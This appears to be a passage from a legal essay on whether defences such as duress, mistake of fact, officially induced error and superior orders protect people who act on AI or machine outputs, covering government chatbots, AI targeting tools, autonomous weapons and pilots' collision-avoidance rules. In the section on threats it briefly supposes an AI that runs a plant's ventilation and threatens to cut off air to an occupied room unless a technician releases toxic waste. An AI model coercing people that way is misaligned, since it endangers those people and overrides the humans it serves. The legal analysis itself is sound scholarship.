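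Under the Model Penal Code, duress requires a threat of unlawful force against a person. Only then does it matter whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* gives the example of a chiropractor who said he had filed false medical claims because a gangster threatened to kill him. New York's statute, published by the State Senate as *Duress*, requires a threat of imminent physical force. Most people would probably approve a doubtful case on a screen to avoid losing their job, but dismissal is not force, and it is often legal.

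In the Krupp trial of 1948, managers of the German arms company argued that the Nazi regime had compelled them to use forced labour. The American judges at Nuremberg rejected the defence, ruling that the fear of losing a job or control of a business did not excuse enslaving thousands of people.

Fear of dismissal has excused a defendant at least once, though not as duress. In 1897 Germany's highest court, the Reichsgericht, acquitted a coachman of negligently injuring a passer-by when his horse bolted. The horse had a habit of trapping the reins under its tail, and the coachman had complained to his employer, who made him drive it anyway. The court held that nobody could expect him to give up his livelihood by refusing to drive.

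German courts later declined to turn this reasoning into a general excuse for intentional crimes. Still, many operators have more in common with the coachman than with Erdemović. An operator may report that a system makes errors, be told to keep working, and then injure someone through the kind of error they reported. If the charge is negligence, the risk of dismissal could be relevant to what a reasonable person would have done. That risk would be a much weaker defense for an operator who knew that a particular output was wrong and carried it out to keep the job.

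### Mistakes of fact and of law

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it means that the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires. A mistake of law can exclude responsibility for the same reason, but a mistaken belief that the conduct is not a crime does not, unless Article 33, on superior orders, applies.

Vallini would acquit a pilot who was misled into mistaking a civilian area for a weapons depot, even if a more careful pilot would have noticed the error, because negligence is not enough for an international crime. A pilot who suspected that civilians were there and accepted the risk could be liable under some versions of international law, though Vallini thinks not under the Rome Statute.

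National courts apply the same logic to a wider range of offences. If a crime requires intention or knowledge, an honest mistake about the relevant fact is usually a defence, even an unreasonable one. If negligence is enough for conviction, the mistake must also be reasonable.

Duress is stricter than mistake about unreasonable beliefs. At the International Criminal Court, someone who honestly but unreasonably believes that a bombing target is military may be acquitted, but an honest and unreasonable belief in a threat is not enough for duress. This is because the mistaken bomber lacks the intention the crime requires, while a person under duress has that intention and asks the court to excuse it.

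Mistakes of fact can be hard to distinguish from mistakes of law. Vallini discusses Grumpelt, a German naval officer who scuttled two U-boats after Germany had agreed to surrender them. Grumpelt said he did not know the terms of the surrender. If that was true, he was ignorant of a legal document, but he also did not know that he was breaking its terms, and Vallini thinks the court would have had to acquit him. The court did not believe him. He would have had no such defence if he had known the terms and merely thought it legal to break them.

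The law is strict about mistakes about what is legal partly because leniency would reward people for not finding out. Where a regime has ordered the crime, leniency would also reward indoctrination. Neither reason is convincing when someone asked the right authority in good faith and got the wrong answer.

### When an official gives the wrong answer

*No Offence Intended* (Mulrooney and Cowan, 2022) traces the American version of officially induced error to *Raley v. Ohio*, a 1959 Supreme Court case. A state commission hunting for communists told witnesses they had a right not to incriminate themselves. A state law had removed that right, and Ohio prosecuted witnesses who had refused to answer. The Supreme Court called this "the most indefensible sort of entrapment". In 1965 it also overturned a protester's conviction for picketing near a courthouse, because the police had told the demonstrators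 where to stand.

American courts call the defence entrapment by estoppel. In *United States v. Batterjee* (2004), a federal appeals court listed its elements:

1. An authorised government official gave the advice.
2. The official knew all the relevant facts.
3. The official told the defendant that the conduct was permissible.
4. The defendant relied on the advice.
5. The reliance was reasonable.

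The Canadian rules come from the case of Jorgensen, a video shop owner whom police charged with selling obscene films that the provincial censor had approved. In 1995 Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote that a defendant relying on official advice must have made an error of law, or of mixed law and fact, considered the legal position before acting, and relied on reasonable but wrong advice from an appropriate official. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously adopted the defence in 2006. If the prosecution proves the offence and the defence succeeds, the court halts the case rather than acquitting the defendant, because it would be unfair for the state to punish what its own official had approved.

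Ireland recognised the defence in 2019, in the case of a bank executive named Casey. He was charged over transactions worth €7.2 billion that had made a bank's deposits look healthier than they were. He said conversations with the financial regulator had led him to think this was acceptable. The Supreme Court found the conversations too vague, and no official had authorised the transactions. For the defence to apply, the court required an accurate and specific question and a specific answer amounting to legal advice.

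In *Ostrowski v Palmer* (2004), by contrast, Australia's High Court refused to excuse a man who had relied on official information. Palmer, a lobster fisherman, had asked the state fisheries office for the current rules, but the papers he received left out the regulation that closed the area where he then fished. The court held that he had made a mistake of law and restored his conviction. According to Armstrong Legal's *Is Official Inducement A Defence?*, a New South Wales court took the same approach in 2010, though judges there can sentence leniently or even dismiss a charge.

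The Australian position is consistent, since Palmer had misunderstood the law. But it is hard to see what his conviction achieved, because the rule is usually meant to make people find out what the law is, and Palmer had gone to the office responsible for it. English law also has no general defence of reliance on official advice, but the courts have sometimes reached a fairer result by stopping a prosecution as an abuse of process. They did so in 1997 for a company that put up advertisements after council planning officers had said it did not need consent.

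### A chatbot that speaks for the state

Governments have begun to give this kind of advice through AI. In May 2026 the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, an app that answers questions using more than 80,000 pages of official guidance. It is partly meant to reduce calls to government helplines, which receive over 100,000 a day. In the government's own tests, it was 90% accurate.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes the group's trial of the app on common tax questions. Some answers were good, but when testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, the answer was no. In fact, the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

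The consumer organisation Which? explains that anyone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer about tax must still pay the tax due and may also face a penalty. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, may have to stand by its own incorrect advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off. Because the chatbot app repeatedly tells users to check its answers against the guidance it links to, Which? thinks a chatbot's error is unlikely to get a penalty overturned.

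These are mostly civil matters, but a similar chatbot could tell someone that they do not need a licence, when operating without one is a crime. In a country that recognises officially induced error, the user would easily meet some of the conditions, having thought about the law, asked before acting and relied on the reply. A chatbot is not an official, but the defence may still be available because people can also rely on what a government publishes. In a 1973 case about river pollution, the US Supreme Court held that a chemical company should have been allowed to show that an agency's published regulations had misled it.

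A defendant would find it harder to show that the adviser knew all the relevant facts. GOV.UK Chat blocks personal information such as phone numbers and bank details, and its designers tried to keep it from answering questions that depend on a user's circumstances. The warnings are a bigger obstacle because they make it less reasonable to rely on an answer without checking it.

But if a warning always defeated the defence, a government could replace its helplines with a chatbot and never have to stand by anything it told the public. A fair rule might depend on what the user did next. A user who read only the first line of an answer has a weak case, but one who followed the link and found nothing that contradicted the answer has done about as much as the law can ask. By then, that user is relying on the official page as well as the chatbot.

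### Tax software and private chatbots

Many taxpayers have told the US Tax Court that commercial software caused the errors in their returns. They are usually contesting a civil penalty, which a taxpayer can avoid by showing reasonable cause and good faith. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the court upheld the penalty and said that tax software is only as good as the information people put into it. It repeated this in *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), where one of the taxpayers had compared her errors to those of Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, who had also used TurboTax. The court replied that no flaw in the program had caused the problem.

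In 2011, a court cancelled a penalty against a taxpayer named Olsen, who had made a mistake while entering data into his tax software. He had bought a more advanced version of his usual program to deal with an unfamiliar form, and the court accepted that the mistake was an isolated slip by someone trying to get it right. Using the software did not excuse him, but the trouble he had taken with it was evidence of good faith.

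These rulings apply only partly to chatbots. The court could point to bad input, because the taxpayers had entered the wrong figures or left something out. The person who asked about giving a house to a sister would have made no such error, so a court would have to decide whether it was careless to believe the answer. That depends on how reliable the system is and what its maker says about it.

It also matters who provides the system. US tax law cancels a penalty caused by wrong written advice from an officer or employee of the tax authority, if the taxpayer asked in writing and supplied accurate information. No such rule applies to advice from TurboTax or a private chatbot such as ChatGPT. The defence of officially induced error is likewise limited to advice from public bodies or officials. Mulrooney and Cowan ask whether courts should extend it to advice from lawyers, but the cases they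 review all involve public bodies or officials. If a lawyer's mistaken advice does not provide this defence, a private chatbot's assurance that an act is legal will not provide it either, however confident or detailed.

A private chatbot's answer can still matter where the offence requires the accused to know the law. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a person does not wilfully evade tax if they sincerely misunderstand their legal duty, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. A defendant charged with such an offence could therefore offer a chatbot's answer as evidence of their belief. For most crimes, the defendant's belief about the law is irrelevant, so an answer from a chatbot with no authority to advise on the law would not excuse them.

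## Which legal tests carry over to a machine's instruction

Lawmakers and judges developed these defences for people who acted on orders, threats or advice from other people. When a program replaces the other person, some of the tests still work, some fail, and the test of what the accused knew gives surprising results. Most scholarship on this problem is about weapons, but much of it also applies to a nurse or a benefits clerk.

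### A machine has no rank

The defence of superior orders in Article 33 of the Rome Statute applies only if the person had a legal duty to obey, which in armed forces comes from rank. Walker-Munro quotes Australia's High Court, which described military service as a relationship in which higher-ranking members may give lawful orders and lower-ranking members must obey them. A program's output cannot create that duty, however firmly it is worded.

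An operator can argue that they were obeying a superior's order if a human ordered them to follow the machine. For example, if a colonel tells analysts to approve every target a program nominates unless they can show that the nomination is wrong, an analyst who approves a target is obeying the colonel. An order can be implicit and addressed to a group, so a standing procedure would probably qualify, and penalties for rejecting too many nominations would help to prove that there was an order. This argument will rarely work outside the armed forces and the police, because few civilian hierarchies are close enough to a military one.

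The court then has to examine the colonel's order, which covers a whole class of cases and may be lawful. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who sees no rule in the law of war that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". If the order was lawful and the analyst mistakenly approved a strike on a civilian, nobody ordered an unlawful act. The analyst's defence is then mistake of fact, and the defence of superior orders adds nothing to it.

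The defence matters more when the human order is itself unlawful. Suppose the colonel forbids analysts to check any of the nominations. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions, so this order could be unlawful even if most of the nominations are correct. An analyst who did not know the order was unlawful could try to rely on Article 33, provided it was not manifestly so.

### What has to be obvious

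The black-flag test from the Kafr Qasim trial requires the illegality to be obvious from the order itself. For an operator, the nearest equivalent to the order is the act shown on the screen. If a program recommends attacking a man and the video shows him with his hands up, the operator can see what a soldier on the spot would see, and the test applies unchanged.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives a reason to expect many such cases. He argues that the main prohibitions in the law of war depend mostly on visible facts, such as a uniform or a white flag, rather than on what people are thinking. He is defending the view that machines can apply these rules, but if he is right, a person with a good picture can apply them too. Bo (2025) disagrees in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*,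 a reply to Heller on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). She argues that deciding whom and what one may attack requires judging context as well as identifying objects. On her view, a single image will often not reveal that an attack is unlawful.

The test of manifest illegality does not cover reasoning that the operator cannot see. Bo notes that regularly changing one's phone number can, together with other indicators, be enough for a system to class someone as a combatant. An analyst who saw that reasoning might find it absurd, but one who sees only a name and a score cannot judge it. A deployer can therefore make an unlawful act less obvious by showing the operator less.

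An interface can also make an unlawful act look lawful. For example, a display might estimate twelve civilian deaths and turn green because the limit for that type of target is fifteen. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, who says that no fixed number can make every strike on a category of targets proportionate. The green label discourages the analyst from asking whether this particular strike is proportionate.

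A soldier who cannot tell that an AI system has nominated the wrong target may still notice that nobody is checking any of its nominations. A court could reasonably hold that an order to approve attacks without checking the targets is manifestly unlawful. This would extend the manifest unlawfulness test, though, because in the classic cases the soldiers could see who their victims were.

Walker-Munro argues that the duty to disobey unlawful orders still applies and now includes a duty to check. The argument starts from a scenario published by the Australian War College, in which an air force pilot relies on AI assessments that lead to an order to attack, and the order turns out to be unlawful. In Walker-Munro's view, military personnel must be aware that such an order might be unlawful and be willing to ask about it. They need not understand the system in depth, just as airline passengers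 trust an autopilot without knowing how it works. But they must be able to take reasonable steps to confirm its output, for example by comparing it with satellite images or reports from the ground. When nobody is about to use force, they usually have more time and should check more.

This fits the Australian statute, with its stricter test of what a soldier should have known. It is less helpful when the operator has no independent evidence to check against. If the drone video, the intercepted calls and the location data have all gone into the program, an operator who reviews them may only repeat its mistake. The comparison with an autopilot is also weaker than it seems, because people usually find out when an autopilot fails but may never discover that a strike killed the wrong man.

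Walker-Munro accepts that there must be procedures for questioning the data. But commanders have to provide them. Without those procedures, a pilot can only refuse every order that depends on AI or trust every one, and it would be harsh to say that this pilot should have known better.

### Two hundred approvals

Knowledge is the hardest test to apply to a machine's instruction, because an operator can know a lot about the errors a system makes without knowing that the instruction on the screen contains one.

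Suppose an analyst approves 200 of the tool's nominations in a month, and every approval leads to an attack. One in ten of the people the tool nominates as fighters is a civilian. The analyst knows this error rate but cannot inspect the tool's reasoning, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the correct nominations from the wrong ones. The rate is realistic, since Scharf and Bazzy cite reports of up to 10% for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system.

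If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that *n* approvals are all correct is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times.

| Approvals | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 44 | 4.4 | 1% |
| 200 | 20 | about 1 in 1.4 billion |

Each approval, taken alone, is 90% likely to be right, but after seven the analyst has more likely than not approved at least one attack on a civilian. After 200, the analyst has almost certainly done so, probably around twenty times.

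**Intention.** *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) quotes Article 30 of the Rome Statute, under which a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The analyst means to hit fighters, not civilians, and each civilian death is a failure by their own standards. It would be different if the analyst recognised a civilian and approved the attack anyway because the tool provided cover.

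**Knowledge.** The second half of the definition is harder. A prosecutor could argue that the analyst was practically certain the month's work would kill civilians. The defence would answer that each charge concerns an attack on one particular person, and that the analyst thought this person was very probably a fighter.

The defence has the better argument on the wording of Article 30. The analyst expects the death, which is a consequence. But the victim's civilian status is a circumstance, and the statute requires awareness that a circumstance exists. The analyst is aware only of a one-in-ten chance that the victim is a civilian. Coco adds that the International Criminal Court has generally required a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome, which may be hard to prove when a system behaves unpredictably.

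The prosecutor has a stronger case against a commander who signs a single order to attack all 200 people on the list, because the commander is practically certain that the order targets some civilians. It should not matter that the commander cannot say which ones, just as it should not matter that someone who sells 200 bottles of water, knowing that twenty contain poison, cannot say which customers will die. If the commander instead has an analyst approve the names one at a time, the same people die, but it is harder to prove that the person who approved each attack knew the target was a civilian.

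A prosecutor could perhaps add up the analyst's approvals and treat them as one act too. But a surgeon who performs 200 operations, each with a 10% risk of death, is equally sure that some patients will die, and nobody calls that murder, because the patients have agreed to the operation and would probably be worse off without it. Near-certainty of harm over a long series is therefore not enough to establish guilt without some judgement about whether the risk was worth taking.

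The near-certainty also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that they all occur in one month out of ten, when a faulty data feed corrupts the entire list. The average is still twenty errors a month, but any given month has a 90% chance of having none. The commander then takes a 10% risk of killing 200 civilians, instead of being practically certain to kill about twenty. A rule that requires near-certainty might apply to a commander whose tool makes independent errors but not to one whose tool makes them all at once, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Real systems probably fall in between, since a tool that misjudges one aid worker is likely to misjudge others.

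Recklessness can be judged on each approval separately, because a 10% chance of killing a civilian is a substantial risk each time and the analyst knows about it. Coco explains that, under the Red Cross commentary on the law of war, a person who accepts the possibility of such a result acts wilfully, and that the Yugoslavia tribunal followed this approach for the crime of attacking civilians. Under the Rome Statute, recklessness is generally not enough for guilt, so the same analyst might be guilty under the law that tribunal applied and innocent at the International Criminal Court.

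The risk must also be unjustified, which depends on the alternatives. If analysts working without the tool get 15% of their targets wrong, following it may save lives. But if five minutes with a second source would have caught half the tool's errors, the analyst cannot defend skipping that check by saying that people do worse without the tool.

**Negligence** covers the analyst who did not know the error rate but should have asked. It would also cover one who carelessly misunderstood it. For example, a tool might correctly classify 90% of both fighters and civilians in a place where 20 out of every 1,000 people are fighters. It would pick out 18 of the 20 fighters, but also 98 of the 980 civilians. An analyst who has heard that the tool is "90% accurate" could think each nomination is 90% likely to be right, when the real figure is about 16%. Bo adds that accuracy on a test sample may not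 carry over to new circumstances in a war.

Negligence is generally not enough for a war crime, so this analyst would probably not face an international trial. A nurse who approved 200 doses in the same way could still be sued, and in some countries could be charged with manslaughter if a patient died and the carelessness was serious enough.

The analyst's state of mind can also change during the month, for example if reports come back that the tool keeps mistaking aid convoys for military ones. The analyst then knows more than the tool's average error rate, so approving another convoy is worse than approving a nomination picked at random. Coco notes that a user may be guilty by omission if they realise that a system is producing unlawful results, have a duty to stop it and deliberately do nothing.

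### Threats and penalties

The test for duress could apply almost unchanged when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the threat. For example, a system that runs the ventilation in a chemical plant might tell a technician that it will cut off the air to an occupied room unless she releases toxic waste into a river. A court that refuses to treat an AI system as a person can count its threat among the "other circumstances" that Article 31 of the Rome Statute covers. The court would have to decide only whether people were about to die or suffer serious injury, not whether the system wanted anything.

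The case might be harder in US states that follow the Model Penal Code, because duress there requires a threat of unlawful force. Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that weapons are not subject to the law of war and so cannot violate it. If a court reasoned the same way about the ventilation system, the technician might have to plead necessity instead and show that she chose the lesser evil.

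Most of the difficulty would lie in the facts. The International Criminal Court requires a real threat, and a chatbot that controls nothing cannot carry out a threat to kill an operator's daughter. Courts that accept a reasonable belief in a threat might still excuse an operator who was deceived. A system that controls an infusion pump or a vehicle might be able to carry out its threat, but the operator may have options that a gunman would not allow, such as switching the system off or calling an engineer. An operator who had such an option and never tried it would struggle to show that giving in was necessary. A threat to publish private messages would not be enough under Article 31, whether it came from a person or a machine.

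Employers usually pressure operators in more ordinary ways. For example, software might lower a clerk's performance score after every override, and a clerk with a low score might lose shifts. The employer chose this rule, so the threat comes from the employer even if it seems to come from the machine, and the clerk has no more claim to duress than the Krupp managers had. The risk of losing shifts may still help the clerk on a charge of negligence, as in the German coachman's case, or at sentencing. The rule would also be useful evidence against the employer, because it shows how little the employer wanted clerks to check the software's instructions.

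### If the operator is innocent, who is left?

An operator may not care whether they are acquitted because they had an excuse or because they lacked a guilty mind. But the difference can decide whether other people are criminally liable, because several kinds of criminal liability depend on somebody else having committed a crime.

Coco applies these legal tests to a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and the weapon destroys a school. The simplest approach is to treat the general as the direct perpetrator, who used the weapon as a tool. The main obstacle is the general's state of mind. The general can be convicted if recklessness is enough, but proof may be lacking if the law requires intent or near-certain knowledge.

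Indirect liability is harder to establish. To convict someone of aiding a crime, or a commander of failing to prevent one, the prosecution must show that another person committed the crime. A machine cannot commit one because it cannot form the necessary mental state. The same problem arises if a human approved the attack by honest mistake, because without a guilty mind there was no war crime to aid or prevent. If the operator did commit the crime but has an excuse, anyone who aided it and any commander who failed to prevent it can still be liable.

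Article 25 of the Rome Statute makes a person liable for committing a crime through another person, even if that other person is not criminally responsible. Some scholars would treat the AI system as this "innocent agent". Coco objects that a system is not a person and that the user is a direct perpetrator anyway.

The innocent-agent rule looks more useful when the agent is the human operator. A commander who knows that a list contains civilians, and has a misled analyst approve it, could be guilty of committing the crime through the analyst, even if the analyst is acquitted. But the commander must have known what the analyst did not. If everyone involved knew only that the tool made mistakes, the Rome Statute may not cover any of them.

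Coco suggests that states consider lowering the mental threshold for liability, perhaps to negligence for people who carelessly design or deploy such systems. This would put the burden on people who can test the tool to find out how often it fails. Coco also discusses strict liability, which requires no fault, but doubts that the existing rules on commanders can be read to include it.

### Turning the operator into a commander

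Scharf and Bazzy believe judges can close the gap without a new treaty. Military commanders can already be liable for subordinates' crimes that they "should have known" about, which is a negligence standard. Scharf and Bazzy propose treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate", so that those who control it would have a commander's duties to train it properly, monitor it and step in when it goes wrong. They count operators, developers and procurement officers among these commanders, because decisions about data and thresholds can shape an attack as much as an order in the field.

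The proposal is attractive because people could no longer avoid liability by remaining ignorant of how a system works, and those who approved a worthless review procedure could also be liable. It would also avoid reopening the Geneva Conventions at a time when governments might weaken them.

Spadaro had already set out the main objections to treating an autonomous weapon as a commander's subordinate. Command is a relationship between people. In the Bemba case, the International Criminal Court listed signs that a commander has effective control, including the power to issue orders and to promote or discipline members of the force. Supporters of the analogy reply that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it or confine it to an area, but a commander can do the same with a cannon, which is not a subordinate.

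Spadaro also argues that command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime and whom the superior could have punished. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who support applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons, point out that a superior can remain liable when a subordinate has an excuse. They therefore consider it enough that the machine carried out the prohibited act. Spadaro answers that an excuse is an exception for someone who could have been guilty, whereas a machine never can be. This reply is convincing because the rule would otherwise make commanders liable for crimes that nobody had committed.

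Crootof (2016) similarly concludes in *War Torts* that nobody is directly guilty of a crime unless some person acted wilfully, whether one compares an autonomous weapon to an ordinary weapon or to a soldier.

Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people around it as accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 for contributing to an attack on a village. Katanga helped supply weapons to the group that committed the crimes, and the judges found that he knew what it intended. The comparison is weak for an army that uses an unreliable tool in the hope of hitting fighters. As Coco observes, the rule used to convict Katanga requires a group of human beings with a shared criminal purpose.

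The first proposal would also have an odd effect on operators. It would treat the analyst with 200 approvals as a "commander", even though the analyst cannot retrain the tool, change its threshold or take it out of service. The analyst would then be liable for what they should have known, and anyone who knows the error rate should know that civilians will die. Scharf and Bazzy say that punishing analysts alone would not correct a bad protocol. But if the analyst, the developer and the general are all commanders, a prosecutor may well start with the analyst, whose name is on the approval.

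### Do honest mistakes leave a gap at all?

Heller (2023) questioned a common assumption in this debate, that something has gone wrong if civilians die and nobody is guilty. He did so as part of a broader argument that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. In Bo's summary, Heller reasons that war already produces deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. For example, a normally reliable missile may malfunction, or a soldier may attack a vehicle that he sincerely but wrongly believes is an enemy tank. Heller considers the gap in responsibility that machines create a concern only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects it to be smaller because machines will misidentify fewer targets.

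Bo agrees that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks people often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears along the chain. The person estimating casualties blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the estimate, and everyone can blame the intelligence. AI adds more links to this chain. Bo also cites research on aviation, where control shifted to automated systems while blame for accidents stayed with pilots.

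She doubts that Heller's comparison is possible. There are few statistics on how often people pick the wrong target, and states have not agreed on what error rate would be acceptable for a machine. People and software also usually work together, so it is hard to say whether an error came from the person or the software.

In his 2025 rejoinder, Heller replies that these are empirical questions and that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show that it performs at least as well as soldiers in that situation. He accepts that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is real and powerful, but says it does harm only when the machine's recommendation is wrong. When the recommendation is right, the danger is that the human will reject it. The rejoinder is mostly about performance and does not return to the gap in responsibility.

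Heller is right that an honest and unforeseeable mistake should not lead to a conviction, whether or not a machine was involved. But the soldier in his missile example is not criminally responsible, as Bo quotes him, as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction". The analyst who approves the 200 nominations does suspect errors and even knows how often they happen, so the fact that an unexpected malfunction can excuse a soldier does not show that the analyst's approval was innocent.

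It is also unclear how to measure whether a gap has grown. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 20 targets a month and get 20% wrong, while the tool produces 200 and gets 10% wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of civilians wrongly attacked has risen from four to twenty. If nobody is guilty in either case, the tool does better under Heller's comparison if we count errors per target, but the analysts do better if we count victims. A tool that speeds up targeting can easily lower the error rate while increasing the number of victims.

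Some form of responsibility may remain even if every individual is innocent. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state is always responsible for the effects of an autonomous weapon, through the commander who authorises its use. Victims might then have a claim against the state, even if no one goes to prison.

Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing people who knowingly took a risk or failed to supervise. That would deal with the analyst's case better than Article 30 does. It could also produce the unfairness she describes in aviation, because operators are there to supervise and their failures are the easiest to prove. The change would be fair to operators only if prosecutors also had to prove that the operators had the time, information and authority to stop the attack.

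## Laws that tell people to follow the machine

In two areas, lawmakers have decided in advance what people should do about a machine's output and who is responsible for the result. Airline pilots must obey their collision avoidance system even if an air traffic controller orders the opposite. In Britain, once the relevant sections of a 2024 act come into force, a person sitting in a self-driving car will not be guilty of an offence when the car drives badly. Both rules protect people more than the defences discussed so far, because a person who complies has usually done nothing that needs an excuse.

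### Climb or descend

Large airliners carry a system, usually called TCAS, that sends radio queries to aircraft within about 14 nautical miles and uses the replies to calculate how soon each will reach its closest point. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's civil aviation agency to its member states, sets out what pilots must know about the system. If two aircraft are on course to pass too close, the system first warns the crew. Then, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. It never instructs the pilot to turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough.

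When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". This gives pilots an unusually strong reason to obey, because a pilot who descends against a command to climb is heading where the other aircraft is going. According to ICAO's training material, that pilot also restricts the options of the other aircraft's system, making it less effective than if the pilot's own aircraft had no system.

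Despite its name, a resolution advisory is now an order. In 2001 its status was less clear.

### The near miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes were flying near Tokyo. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of the city towards flight 958, a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. Suzuki (鈴木, 2012) reconstructs what happened almost second by second in *日本航空機ニアミス事故と刑事司法*, an article on the case and criminal justice.

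An alarm on the controllers' console sounded 56 seconds before the aircraft met, instead of the normal three minutes, because the software did not allow for the 747's turn. A trainee controller meant to send flight 958, the DC-10, down but said "907", the 747's flight number, by mistake. The 747's captain read the instruction back, and neither the trainee nor the supervisor noticed the error. A second or two later, the onboard systems issued instructions for the DC-10 to descend and the 747 to climb. The DC-10's crew followed their system's instruction, but the 747's captain kept descending, as the controller had said.

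Both aircraft were descending, and the captain finally had to dive. The 747 passed under the DC-10. The captain estimated the gap at about ten metres, though investigators later put it nearer sixty. The dive threw passengers and crew into the air and injured 57 people.

The captain gave six reasons for not climbing. He could see the other aircraft, he had already begun to descend, and a climb would take time. He feared a stall in the thin air. He assumed that the controller, who could see the whole airspace, wanted him below the other aircraft, and he did not know whether that aircraft had a collision avoidance system. These were sensible things for an experienced pilot to consider, but several misled him. Investigators found that the 747 could have climbed and that pilots at that height can hardly judge another aircraft's path by eye until it is very close. Every Japan Airlines aircraft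 had a collision avoidance system.

Under Japanese law, pilots had to obey controllers' instructions or face a fine. Under an official circular, they were to follow a resolution advisory unless they judged it dangerous, and departing from a controller's instruction in order to follow the advisory was not an offence. But no rule expressly stated whether the instruction or the advisory took priority when they conflicted.

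### Überlingen

The investigators' report on the near miss, published on 12 July 2002, recommended that ICAO stress the importance of obeying the system over a controller. Eleven days earlier, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo plane had collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

The Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb from their collision-avoidance system and an instruction to descend from the controller, and they descended. The DHL crew also descended, following their own system's instruction. FlightGlobal reported that both crews were following their own countries' standard procedures. Russian procedure gave priority to the controller and European procedure to the system. ICAO's rules permitted both, since they left the final choice to the pilot's "best judgement".

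German investigators concluded that the system can work only if the crew follows its command. Flight International quotes their report and adds that the Tupolev's flight manual, and even guidance from the system's manufacturer, gave the controller's instructions priority over the system's. In 1997, ICAO had circulated training objectives that told pilots to follow the system when the two conflicted, but this was one line in an attachment to a letter.

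ICAO then changed its operating procedures to tell pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an article on the legal aftermath of the near miss. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, which IATA, the airline industry's trade body, wrote with the European air traffic agency, gives the main exception: the crew must respond immediately "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aircraft". Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier instruction.

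The rule determines what the pilot should do, but it does not grant immunity. The 2002 letter states that pilots remain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. A pilot who obeyed and still hit something would argue in defense that they had done exactly what the rules required.

### Who went to court

Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee and the supervisor with causing injury through professional negligence, but did not charge the 747's captain. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers in 2006, partly because the aircraft would have passed 1,000 feet apart if the 747 had descended and the DC-10 had stayed level. An appeal court reversed the verdict in 2008, calling this scenario unrealistic because nobody could expect the DC-10 to stay level in such an emergency. It gave them suspended sentences of one year for the trainee and eighteen months for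 the supervisor. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one in October 2010. The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010) reports that both controllers also lost their jobs.

The judges disagreed about the captain's decision to follow the controller. The majority did not consider it abnormal, because no rule gave either instruction priority, and so held that the trainee's slip had caused the injuries. It thought the lack of a rule meant only that the controllers were not solely to blame. Judge Ryuko Sakurai, dissenting, thought disobeying the system was so dangerous that the controllers could not have foreseen it, especially as their screens did not display its commands. She blamed the authorities and the airline for failing to tell pilots which instruction came first.

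Sakurai's argument would be much stronger under today's rule. A controller could reasonably expect pilots to follow the system, and a captain who did not would be disobeying a clear instruction. A rule that protects people who follow a machine therefore also exposes those who don't to blame, and it can excuse others whose mistakes the machine should have corrected.

Suzuki points out that the passengers would probably have been safer if the controller had been asleep, because both crews would then have heard only their own systems. Suzuki also complains more broadly that criminal trials focus on the individual whose mistake is easiest to understand. The investigators had listed eleven contributing factors, including the late alarm and poor training.

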